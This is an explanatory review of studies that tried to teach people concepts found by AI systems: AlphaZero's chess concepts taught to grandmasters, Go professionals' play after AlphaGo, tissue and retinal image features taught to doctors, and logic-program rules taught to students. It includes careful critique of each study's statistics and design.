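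The student then trained on some of the prototypes, adjusting its probabilities for every possible move in each position towards those of the finished program. It was tested on how often it ranked the same move first as the finished program did in prototypes it had not trained on.

For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a stronger player might help. The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have been unusually instructive in general, as well as examples of one concept.

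This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper attributes this to requiring that the student agree with the finished program less than 20% of the time. Some candidates may therefore have dropped out because every saved version agreed with the finished program too often to serve as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

The researchers looked for novel concepts in two ways. First, before searching for concepts, they chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. Concepts from these positions probably formed late in training, so they are more likely to be advanced.

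Afterwards they tested each remaining vector against human games. They took the $k$ most important directions in the activations from human games and rebuilt the vector as closely as possible from a weighted sum of them. They did the same with AlphaZero's games. If $e_{\text{human}}(k)$ and $e_{\text{AZ}}(k)$ are the errors that remain, the novelty score is

$$e_{\text{human}}(k) - e_{\text{AZ}}(k).$$

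A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both filters.

Both filters use machines to predict what people will find new and learnable. The student shares its design and much of its training with its teacher, and unlike a person, it receives a probability for every move. A concept passes the novelty filter if human games describe it even slightly less well than AlphaZero's games do. A concept could therefore pass both filters and still be familiar to grandmasters, or impossible for them to learn.

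### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each person, so the study covered 13 concepts in all. It had three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. The puzzles were prototypes.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred.
3. The grandmaster tried four new puzzles per concept.

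The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They never told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Probability of such a gain without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 21% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 33% |
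| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 50% |

The published table lists the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15 and the gain as 6 percentage points, but that gain fits a score of 7 of 16.

The last column is calculated from the counts. If a grandmaster had learned nothing, each correct answer would be equally likely to come from either set of puzzles. The first grandmaster gave five correct answers, and the probability that all five would come from the second set by chance is about 2%. The other three gains could easily be due to chance. The probability of a total gain as large as the four grandmasters' combined is also about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall result.

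Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because a net gain of 11 puzzles with this mix of rises, ties and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

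The paper describes in most detail a concept that one grandmaster apparently learned, improving from none of four puzzles to two of four. In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural move, bringing a bishop to a square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which makes the seemingly pointless detour useful. A few moves later, White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, even though the usual count makes this a trade of nine points for six. The same sacrifice would lose if the black pawn had not advanced.

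Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move. In one continuation, White sacrifices a pawn near its own king to open the position. The grandmaster missed this idea too and, after seeing AlphaZero's line, called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Grandmasters have long known that they can provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces. If anything is new, it is knowing when to combine these ideas, which the description does not explain.

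The paper gives no comparable account of a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn. The researchers withhold individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't check whether a player misunderstood an idea or found another good move.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not have raised their scores just by remembering the solutions from the second phase. But they might have learned something much more general than the 13 concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player could guess that the next answer would be a quiet, odd-looking move and not an obvious capture. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that world champions are less susceptible to such a hint because they look for hidden ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests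 that even these players did not at first look for AlphaZero's kind of move.

A teaching test needs a comparison group, and one would have helped to settle this. For the student networks, the comparison was a set of networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers could have made a similar comparison with the grandmasters without recruiting anyone else. Each player could have studied prototypes for half of the concepts and random AlphaZero positions for the other half, then tried new puzzles on all the concepts. If scores had risen equally on both halves, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style. A larger rise on the concepts they had studied would have been evidence that they learned those concepts.

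The scoring also makes the results less certain. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who found a different but equally good move got no credit. This could have happened often, because the concepts came from positions where even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred another move. A player could also gain points by imitating AlphaZero's style without playing any better. Having a strong chess program rate every answer would have been more informative, because a near miss would have earned more credit than a blunder.

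Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one difficult puzzle could change a concept's score by a quarter. The study also ended soon after the lesson, so it didn't measure whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or used them in tournaments.

Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and the result a proof of concept. A 2023 draft of their paper gave the scores as percentages, while the version published in 2025 shows how few puzzles the scores are based on.

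Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The researchers published the puzzles they used but could not share AlphaZero's code or its games, which are proprietary. Another team could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and still competes at the highest level. Recruiting world champions would be harder, and weaker players might need different lessons. The grandmasters' lessons consisted of lines recommended by a chess program, and *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that such lines are often too hard for most players to follow.

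### Putting a program's ideas into words

Schut and colleagues used examples partly because their method does not produce a written description. They also worried that any description would resemble existing concepts, since its words already have meanings. The same worry led Hewitt and colleagues to propose coining new words for machine concepts. Schut and colleagues did map how their vectors relate to known concepts, and linked the concept with the bishop detour to gaining space and recapturing material. These links give a rough idea of the concept, but a player couldn't use them to find a move.

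Press and Golubev tried more directly to explain a program's moves in words. Their method, BinProp, compares positions that could arise after the best move with those that could arise after a weaker one, and looks for a property that only the first group has. A language model generates the properties, writing each as a small program that returns true or false for any position. BinProp keeps a property if it is more common in winning positions than in losing ones. For instance, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions in their collection and 5.5% of the losing ones.

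A property can fit the examples by accident. "Black has a pawn on d6" may hold in every position after the good move and in none after the weaker one, yet have nothing to do with why the good move works. Press and Golubev therefore test each property on 24 new positions. Eight follow the good move, eight follow the weaker move, and eight come from lines that start like the good one but in which the player then makes a mistake and loses the advantage. The property's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

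When Press and Golubev asked language models for properties directly, the average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. BinProp raised the range to between 17.4% and 29.6%, with the highest score coming from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores are still below the roughly 35% that a program answering true or false at random would average, and most of the properties remain poor guides to new positions.

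Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the margin of error runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the true figure could be 50%. The study did not test whether anyone played better after reading the explanations. BinProp can describe how the positions after a good move differ from those after a bad one, but it doesn't look inside the chess program, which may have chosen the move for some other reason.

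### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Go provides a different kind of evidence, because researchers have records of millions of decisions but no record of what the players studied. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and within about a year professionals could practise with other superhuman programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs.

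A superhuman program called KataGo rated every move. It chose its own move in the same position and estimated the probability of winning after each of the two. A move's quality is

$$100 - (w_{\text{KataGo}} - w_{\text{player}}),$$

where both probabilities are percentages. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97. Unlike the scoring in the chess study, this gives nearly full credit for a good alternative.

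The quality of professional play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. A gain of 0.60 points is small for one move, but it adds up because each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

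The study had no comparison group of professionals without the programs, so it can't rule out other causes. But the programs probably caused the rise, because it was sudden and came after more than six decades with little change.

### Concepts or memorised moves?

Professionals could have improved by memorising KataGo's favourite moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues ran five checks on this explanation:

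- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new in the records, yet quality also rose from move 21 to move 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. These improved too, although the opponent's move should have interrupted any memorised sequence.
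- They counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Players still left known sequences earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had come before 2016, so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together, these checks make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they are less convincing about memorised fragments. Players know many standard exchanges for a single corner of the Go board, so a game can be new as a whole while each of its four corners follows a familiar pattern. Players may also have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, since it may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first, and professionals can prepare replies to common mistakes.

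There is good evidence that they did memorise corner patterns. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before professionals had access to a superhuman program, the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. Afterwards their share rose as high as 37%. One pattern that had hardly ever appeared before became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on later stages of the game, as we would expect if they had prepared the patterns at home.

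Choi and colleagues found less variety, while Shin and colleagues found more novelty. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. If most players adopt the same few new corner patterns, variety within a corner falls, but players can still combine those patterns in ways that have never occurred before, producing new games.

The strongest players adopted the new patterns most. In 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their moves, a player needs great skill to understand why a pattern works and how to continue from it. If so, the best players learned to understand the patterns as well as play them. But the best players may also spend more time studying with programs or have more to gain from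 careful preparation, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Go players have had to work out for themselves why Go programs choose their moves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* complains that the programs are poor partners for reviewing a game because they are too strong and can't discuss it. Players can still try a move, see how the program replies and compare the winning probabilities as often as they like. The grandmasters in the chess study could not do this. Schut and colleagues suggest adding it to future lessons so that players could find out why AlphaZero rejected their moves.

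The improvement in later moves suggests that Go professionals learned something more general than opening patterns, such as a better sense of which exchanges are worthwhile. Neither study identifies what they learned. To find out, researchers could give professionals positions where no standard corner pattern applies and ask them to explain their moves. They could then check whether the players who give a particular reason also find good moves in other positions where that reason applies.

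## Teaching doctors what image models found in tissue slides and eye scans

The chess and Go studies relied on programs to judge whether people had improved. In medicine, researchers can also check what people learned against facts about patients, such as how long they lived. They have tried to teach people two signals that networks found in medical images and experts had not been using. The first is a pattern of tumour cells beside fat, which predicts survival in colon cancer. Pathologists learned to recognise it about 90% of the time. The second is a set of slight differences between men's and women's retinas. Ophthalmologists who learned these differences could tell a man's retina from a woman's only about two times in three.

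### A network that predicts survival

After a surgeon removes a colon tumour, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. At stage II the cancer has grown deep into or through the bowel wall, and at stage III it has reached the lymph nodes. Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small share of stage II patients and can have serious side effects, so doctors want to know who is at high risk.

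Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a network to estimate this risk, using slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria. Nobody told it which details mattered. A separate network first located the tumour. The risk network then took in patches of that region, each about half a millimetre wide, and gave the patient a score. Training made this product as large as possible:

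$$\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{deaths}} \frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j:\,T_j \ge T_i} e^{f(X_j)}}$$

Here $f(X_i)$ is the score for patient $i$'s slides, and $T_i$ is the time of death or of the last record. Each death from the cancer adds one fraction, which compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation at that time. If three patients have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the patient with a score of 2 dies next, the fraction is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or about 0.67. A higher score for that patient would raise the fraction.

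In two further groups of patients, the network's AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69. The AUC is the probability that a patient who died of the cancer within five years had a higher score than one who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The network was only moderately accurate, but it used information that pathologists did not record. Nine standard features, such as the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread, explained just 18% of the variation in its scores.

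### Sorting the patches into groups

To find out what else the scores depended on, Wulczyn and colleagues sorted the patches by appearance:

1. They passed 100,000 tumour patches through another network, which had learned from ordinary photographs to judge how similar two images are. This gave an activation vector for each patch.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorted the vectors into 200 groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest of 200 centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps.
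3. For each patient in the two further groups, the researchers calculated what percentage of the tumour patches fell into each group.
4. They fitted a weighted sum of these percentages to the risk scores.
5. Pathologists described sample patches from the ten most useful groups, without knowing the risk scores or what had happened to the patients.

Together, the 200 groups explained 73% of the variation in risk scores among the first set of patients and 80% among the second. The best ten explained about 60%. Patches in the highest-risk group had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group. They showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells among fat cells, and the researchers named this pattern the tumour adipose feature. The percentage of a patient's patches in this group predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66 in the first set and 0.68 in the second,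 nearly as well as the whole network.

The groups came from the similarity network, which had learned nothing about survival. The fat pattern is therefore a visible proxy for something the risk network computes, and may not exactly match any of that network's features.

### Learning to recognise the pattern

Five of the paper's authors then learned to spot the pattern. Two were pathologists who specialise in tissue, and three were not. They studied 50 patches from the group. Half were the closest to its centre, like the prototypes in the chess study, and half were chosen at random to show its variety. After practising on 50 more patches with feedback, they sorted 200 new ones, half of which came from the group. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the other three between 90.0% and 95.5%.

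"Right" here means agreeing with the algorithm. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the algorithm. These figures imply that both gave the same "wrong" answer on 16 patches, when only two or three such matches would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. They had apparently formed a shared concept slightly different from the machine's group. Their concept may even have been better, because sorting patches by appearance can mix several things together. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which used similar groups, warns that there may be no precise definition that fits every patch in a group.

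There was no comparison group. Someone told only to look for "tumour cells beside fat" might have done almost as well without studying the 50 examples.

### Testing the pattern on other patients

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether the pattern still predicted survival when people looked for it. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied the examples and practised on old cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients under ordinary microscopes, without knowing who had died, and rated the pattern as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

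At first they gave the same rating in 72% of cases, and agreed in 90% on whether the pattern was widespread. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.68, because most cases were not widespread, so $\kappa$ = 0.22/0.32, or 0.69. For tumour cells in small vessels, a sign that pathologists routinely report, earlier studies found values of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides.

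After four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread pattern had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). The next table gives hazard ratios, adjusted for stage, which compare death rates with those of patients who lacked the pattern. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Extent of the pattern | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
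| Several places | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues say the risk increases with the amount of the pattern, but these figures look more like a threshold, since only the widespread pattern was associated with more deaths. Their main planned analysis combined "several places" with "widespread" and found a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause. The ratio for death from the cancer was 1.86, but the records attributed only 36 deaths to the cancer, and this result could be due to chance.

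Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) called this, to the team's knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. Other pathologists had independently described the same kind of feature, direct contact between tumour and fat cells, as a warning sign they call SARIFA. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) matched the machine-learned feature to SARIFA, and a 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, also reports substantial overlap. The independent discovery shows that people could find this pattern without a network, and it makes the pattern more likely to be real. In a 2026 study of over 4,000 patients, *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*,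 direct contact with fat was also more common in tumours that deep learning rated as high-risk.

### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Ophthalmologists did not know that men's and women's retinas looked different until 2017, when Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*). The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. In 2021, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, although accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another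 hospital.

Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. When the network predicted a person's sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Such a map doesn't show what to look for in the highlighted area. These maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks, so they may not reflect how the best network worked.

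Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, went further and turned such clues into testable hypotheses. They used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes to train and test a network that classified each eye as male or female. Its AUC was 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. Besides making maps, they altered photographs to make the network's answer more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these clues the researchers listed 14 possible differences, such as "men's vessels have more branches", and measured them in 100 new photographs.

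Nine of the differences appeared in those photographs, and five appeared again in another 400. In men, the vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. The second check was important because the size of the optic disc had differed by 0.71 standard deviations in the first set but differed by only 0.12 in the second.

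The researchers then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. For each of 100 pairs, participants saw a man's and a woman's retina side by side and had to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, before judging another 100 pairs without feedback.

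| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups improved by 14 points, far more than chance would explain. They did better during practice than afterwards, perhaps because the practice pairs were easier or because people needed the feedback. No group practised without the presentation, so the gain can't be credited to the explanation alone.

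Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with an older study of sexing day-old chicks, in which novices matched professionals once they knew which feature to look for. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

### Why the fat pattern was easier to teach

The pathologists' 90% measures how well they recognised a pattern, whereas the ophthalmologists' 66% measures how well they used several cues to work out a fact about the patient. The 66% is comparable with the fat pattern's AUC of 0.66 to 0.68 for survival, because an AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. By that measure, the two lessons were about equally informative.

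The fat pattern and the retinal cues differed in how much of the network's ability they captured. The fat pattern predicted survival nearly as well as the network it came from. With the retinal cues, people did nearly as well as Delavari and colleagues' small network, but fell far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' network, which must use much information that nobody has taught people to see.

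One reason is that the fat pattern is a single, visible thing, while the retinal signal consists of many weak ones. Each of the five confirmed differences was between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes and the averages differ by $d$ standard deviations, picking the retina with the more typically male value succeeds with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

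where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the number of junctions, the largest difference, this is 58%. If all five cues were independent, their combined $d$ would be the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.55, and the best possible score would be 65%. The real limit should be lower, because four of the five cues describe the same network of vessels. Since people scored 66%, they may have noticed something during practice that the measurements missed.

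A computer can combine many more cues than people, who would struggle to weigh so many small measurements by eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined measurements of colour, disc shape and the course of the vessels, and reached an AUC of 0.78.

Existing vocabulary probably helped the pathologists too. They already had words for fat and for tumour cells that have lost their normal structure, so they only had to learn that the combination mattered. But vocabulary seems less important here than the visibility and number of cues. Ophthalmologists also have words for vessels and the optic disc, yet they had difficulty because "slightly darker than average" means little without a good sense of the average.

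### Artefacts of the scanner or hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a particular scanner for its sickest patients. A network could then predict illness from traces the scanner leaves in the image, and a doctor who learned to spot those traces would learn nothing about the disease. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) calls reliance on such misleading features shortcut learning. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) cites a study whose title describes a real case: "Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables".

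Sorting images into groups can reveal artefacts. One of Wulczyn and colleagues' ten groups consisted of out-of-focus patches, mostly of less aggressive tumour. It was associated with lower risk scores in the first set of patients but had no reliable effect in the second. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, retinal specialists looked at ten images from each group and named what the images had in common. The possible labels included "poor image quality". This safeguard works only for artefacts that people can see, so it would miss a trace as faint as the pixel changes that make a network mistake a cat for a deer.

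Teaching people can help check that a model's finding isn't an artifact of its training images. The pathologists in Monza used microscopes and glass slides from a different hospital in a different country, so a quirk of the scanner in Graz can't explain their results. The evidence for the retinal cues is weaker in this respect, because the photographs used to confirm the five differences came from the same Vancouver hospital as some of the training photographs. Delavari and colleagues did exclude diseased eyes, since some diseases may be more common in one sex, and the men and women in their later sets were of similar age.

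*From Explainable to Explained AI* suggests testing an explanation by trying to prove it wrong. Researchers move a window across an image and check whether the network's output changes as predicted when the feature comes into view. If the risk network relies on the fat pattern, its score should rise when fat beside tumour cells enters the window.

People can learn false things from a poor system even if nobody is trying to teach them. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes an experiment in which this happened to users of a low-performing system that gave no explanations. Adding explanations reduced the problem.

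### Recognising a feature without knowing why it predicts

A pathologist can recognise the fat pattern without knowing why patients who have it die sooner. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that the fat may reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, that fat cells may help the tumour, or that the pattern may mark a tumour with an irregular, invading edge. Reitsam and colleagues link the pattern to changes in fat metabolism and the immune response.

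Why the pattern predicts survival matters for treatment. A drug that stops fat cells from helping the tumour might save lives if they do help it, but would do nothing if the pattern only marks an irregular edge. The pattern would predict survival equally well in either case. The studies also used past cases, in which differences in treatment may have affected who survived. A pathologist who sees the widespread pattern can therefore say that the patient is at higher risk, but not that chemotherapy would reduce that risk.

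### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found more candidate features but have rarely tried to teach them. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), by the team behind the retinal lessons, studied people with diabetic eye disease. The Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* reports that the researchers used 2,967 photographs and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease to rule out some possible shortcuts. The network's maps suggest that women may be more prone to swelling at the centre of the retina, and men to severe growth of new vessels. The team still has to confirm this, according to the University of British Columbia.

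Other studies measure how well doctors do with a network's help. In *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* (2026), ten doctors looked for blood clots on brain scans, and their average AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.81 when a network assisted them. Nobody tested whether they had become better at finding clots without the network.

Even this kind of test is rare for explanations based on prototypes. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the explanations on people, and only one involved practising clinicians. In that study, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a network's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. A test of teaching would also need a fourth round, in which the clinicians worked alone again on new images, and a comparison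 group that had practised without the explanations.

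## Teaching people rules that a machine learned

Researchers had to sort image patches into groups, or alter photographs and work out what had changed, to extract lessons from the medical networks. Other programs learn rules that people can read from the start. These rules should be easy to teach if the main obstacle is the form in which a machine stores its knowledge. Researchers in London and Bamberg tested this in four experiments between 2016 and 2025. In the first, people did far better with the machine's rules than without them. In the second, explanations helped people on some problems and hurt them on others. In the last two, explanations made no reliable difference overall.

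### How a program learns a rule from family facts

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning whose result is a short logic program. The learner starts with background facts, examples of a relation, and counterexamples. Muggleton and colleagues, who ran the first of the four experiments, used a family tree that includes these facts:

- father(jake, john) and father(jake, alice)
- mother(matilda, john) and mother(matilda, alice)
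- father(john, harry) and mother(alice, ted)

The first fact means that Jake is John's father. Suppose an unknown relation, p, holds between Jake and Harry, Jake and Ted, Matilda and Harry, and Matilda and Ted. It does not hold between Jake and Alice, or between Alice and Harry.

A system such as Metagol, which Muggleton and colleagues used, looks for rules by filling in templates. One template is "p holds between X and Y if q holds between X and Z, and r holds between Z and Y", where q and r can be any relations. If both are "father", the rule covers Jake and Harry but none of the other three pairs. The four pairs go through four different combinations of father and mother, so the system would need four such rules. It can do better by inventing a relation of its own, t:

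```
p(X,Y) :- t(X,Z), t(Z,Y).
t(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
t(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". All four examples follow from this program and neither counterexample does, so the system accepts it. A person can see that t means "parent" and p means "grandparent", although the system has no names for them. Inventing "parent" saves only one rule here, but for "great-grandparent" it reduces eight rules to three.

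A handful of examples is enough because the templates and background facts exclude nearly every other rule. People wrote these templates and facts, which serve as the system's prior. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) describes a similar technique in Microsoft Excel, which uses a few examples from the user to work out how to transform text, since users would not type in thousands. A survey with the same main title, *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), argues that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language.

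### Students and an invented chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues tested whether such a program could teach people something they had failed to learn from examples. They disguised the relation to be learned, grandparent, as chemistry by replacing people's names with two-letter codes and calling the relation "exothermic". The participants were 43 students of cognitive science who already knew Prolog, the language the rules were written in.

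Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The others wrote rules that were too narrow or too broad, or wrote nothing. All 22 then answered seven questions about new cases, saw the rules that Metagol had learned, and answered seven more. A separate group of 21 students did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rules.

| Group | Average after examples alone | Average after the rules |
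|---|---|---|
| Examples first (without the student who found the rule) | 1.76 of 7 | 5.24 of 7 |
| Rules only | – | 4.33 of 7 |

The second group had no earlier practice with the questions, so practice can't explain its score. The rules raised scores by 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points, compared with studying examples alone. This slightly overstates the gain because it leaves out the successful student. Including that student's perfect score lowers the gain to about 33 points.

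This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, Michie's term for machine learning that teaches people to do better than they would from the data alone. But the students had known what a grandparent is since childhood. The rules helped them recognise a familiar structure behind unfamiliar codes, which is easier than learning a structure no person has thought of. They could also read Prolog, so the notation was no obstacle.

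An earlier experiment in the same paper found that even short rules can be hard to understand. In it, 78 students read programs for four family relations, answered questions and tried to name each relation. Only 32 correctly named "ancestor", which takes at most four rules, while 54 correctly named "great-grandparent", although some had seen the version with eight rules. The "ancestor" program refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. Students who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on the questions, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Finding the name may have helped them answer, or the students who understood the program may have been better at both tasks.

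### The Island Game and the cognitive window

Ai and colleagues moved from classification to strategy, using noughts and crosses. In three early trials, explanations had no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the school students in one trial had too much to take in. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each such set of three corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses. Two territories from a set form a pair if the third is still free.

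A logic-based learner produced a rule for each of three kinds of position:

- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair and, once the opponent has blocked it, lets you use the rule for winning in two.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied nine more, and then chose moves in rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. Everyone saw the correct answers while studying. Half also received explanations in words and pictures of why one move worked and another did not. The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose starting scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

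Explanations improved the workers' choices in positions they could win in two moves (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference about 3% of the time). Explanations made no clear difference in positions that took one move to win. In positions that took three moves, scores fell among people who had received explanations (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for this with a cognitive window, a range of complexity within which an explanation can help. It has two limits. One concerns how many possible programs a learner has to search through to find the right one. With $m$ templates, $p$ relations and at most $j$ conditions per rule, the number of programs with $n$ rules is about

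$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In this study $m$ was 4, and $p$ and $j$ were both 2, so each extra rule multiplied the number of possible programs by $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could handle two rules, or 1,024 possible programs. The strategy for winning in three takes seven rules when written out in full, or about 34 billion possible programs. The researchers predict that people taught a strategy beyond their limit will learn only part of it and play worse than if they had learned none of it.

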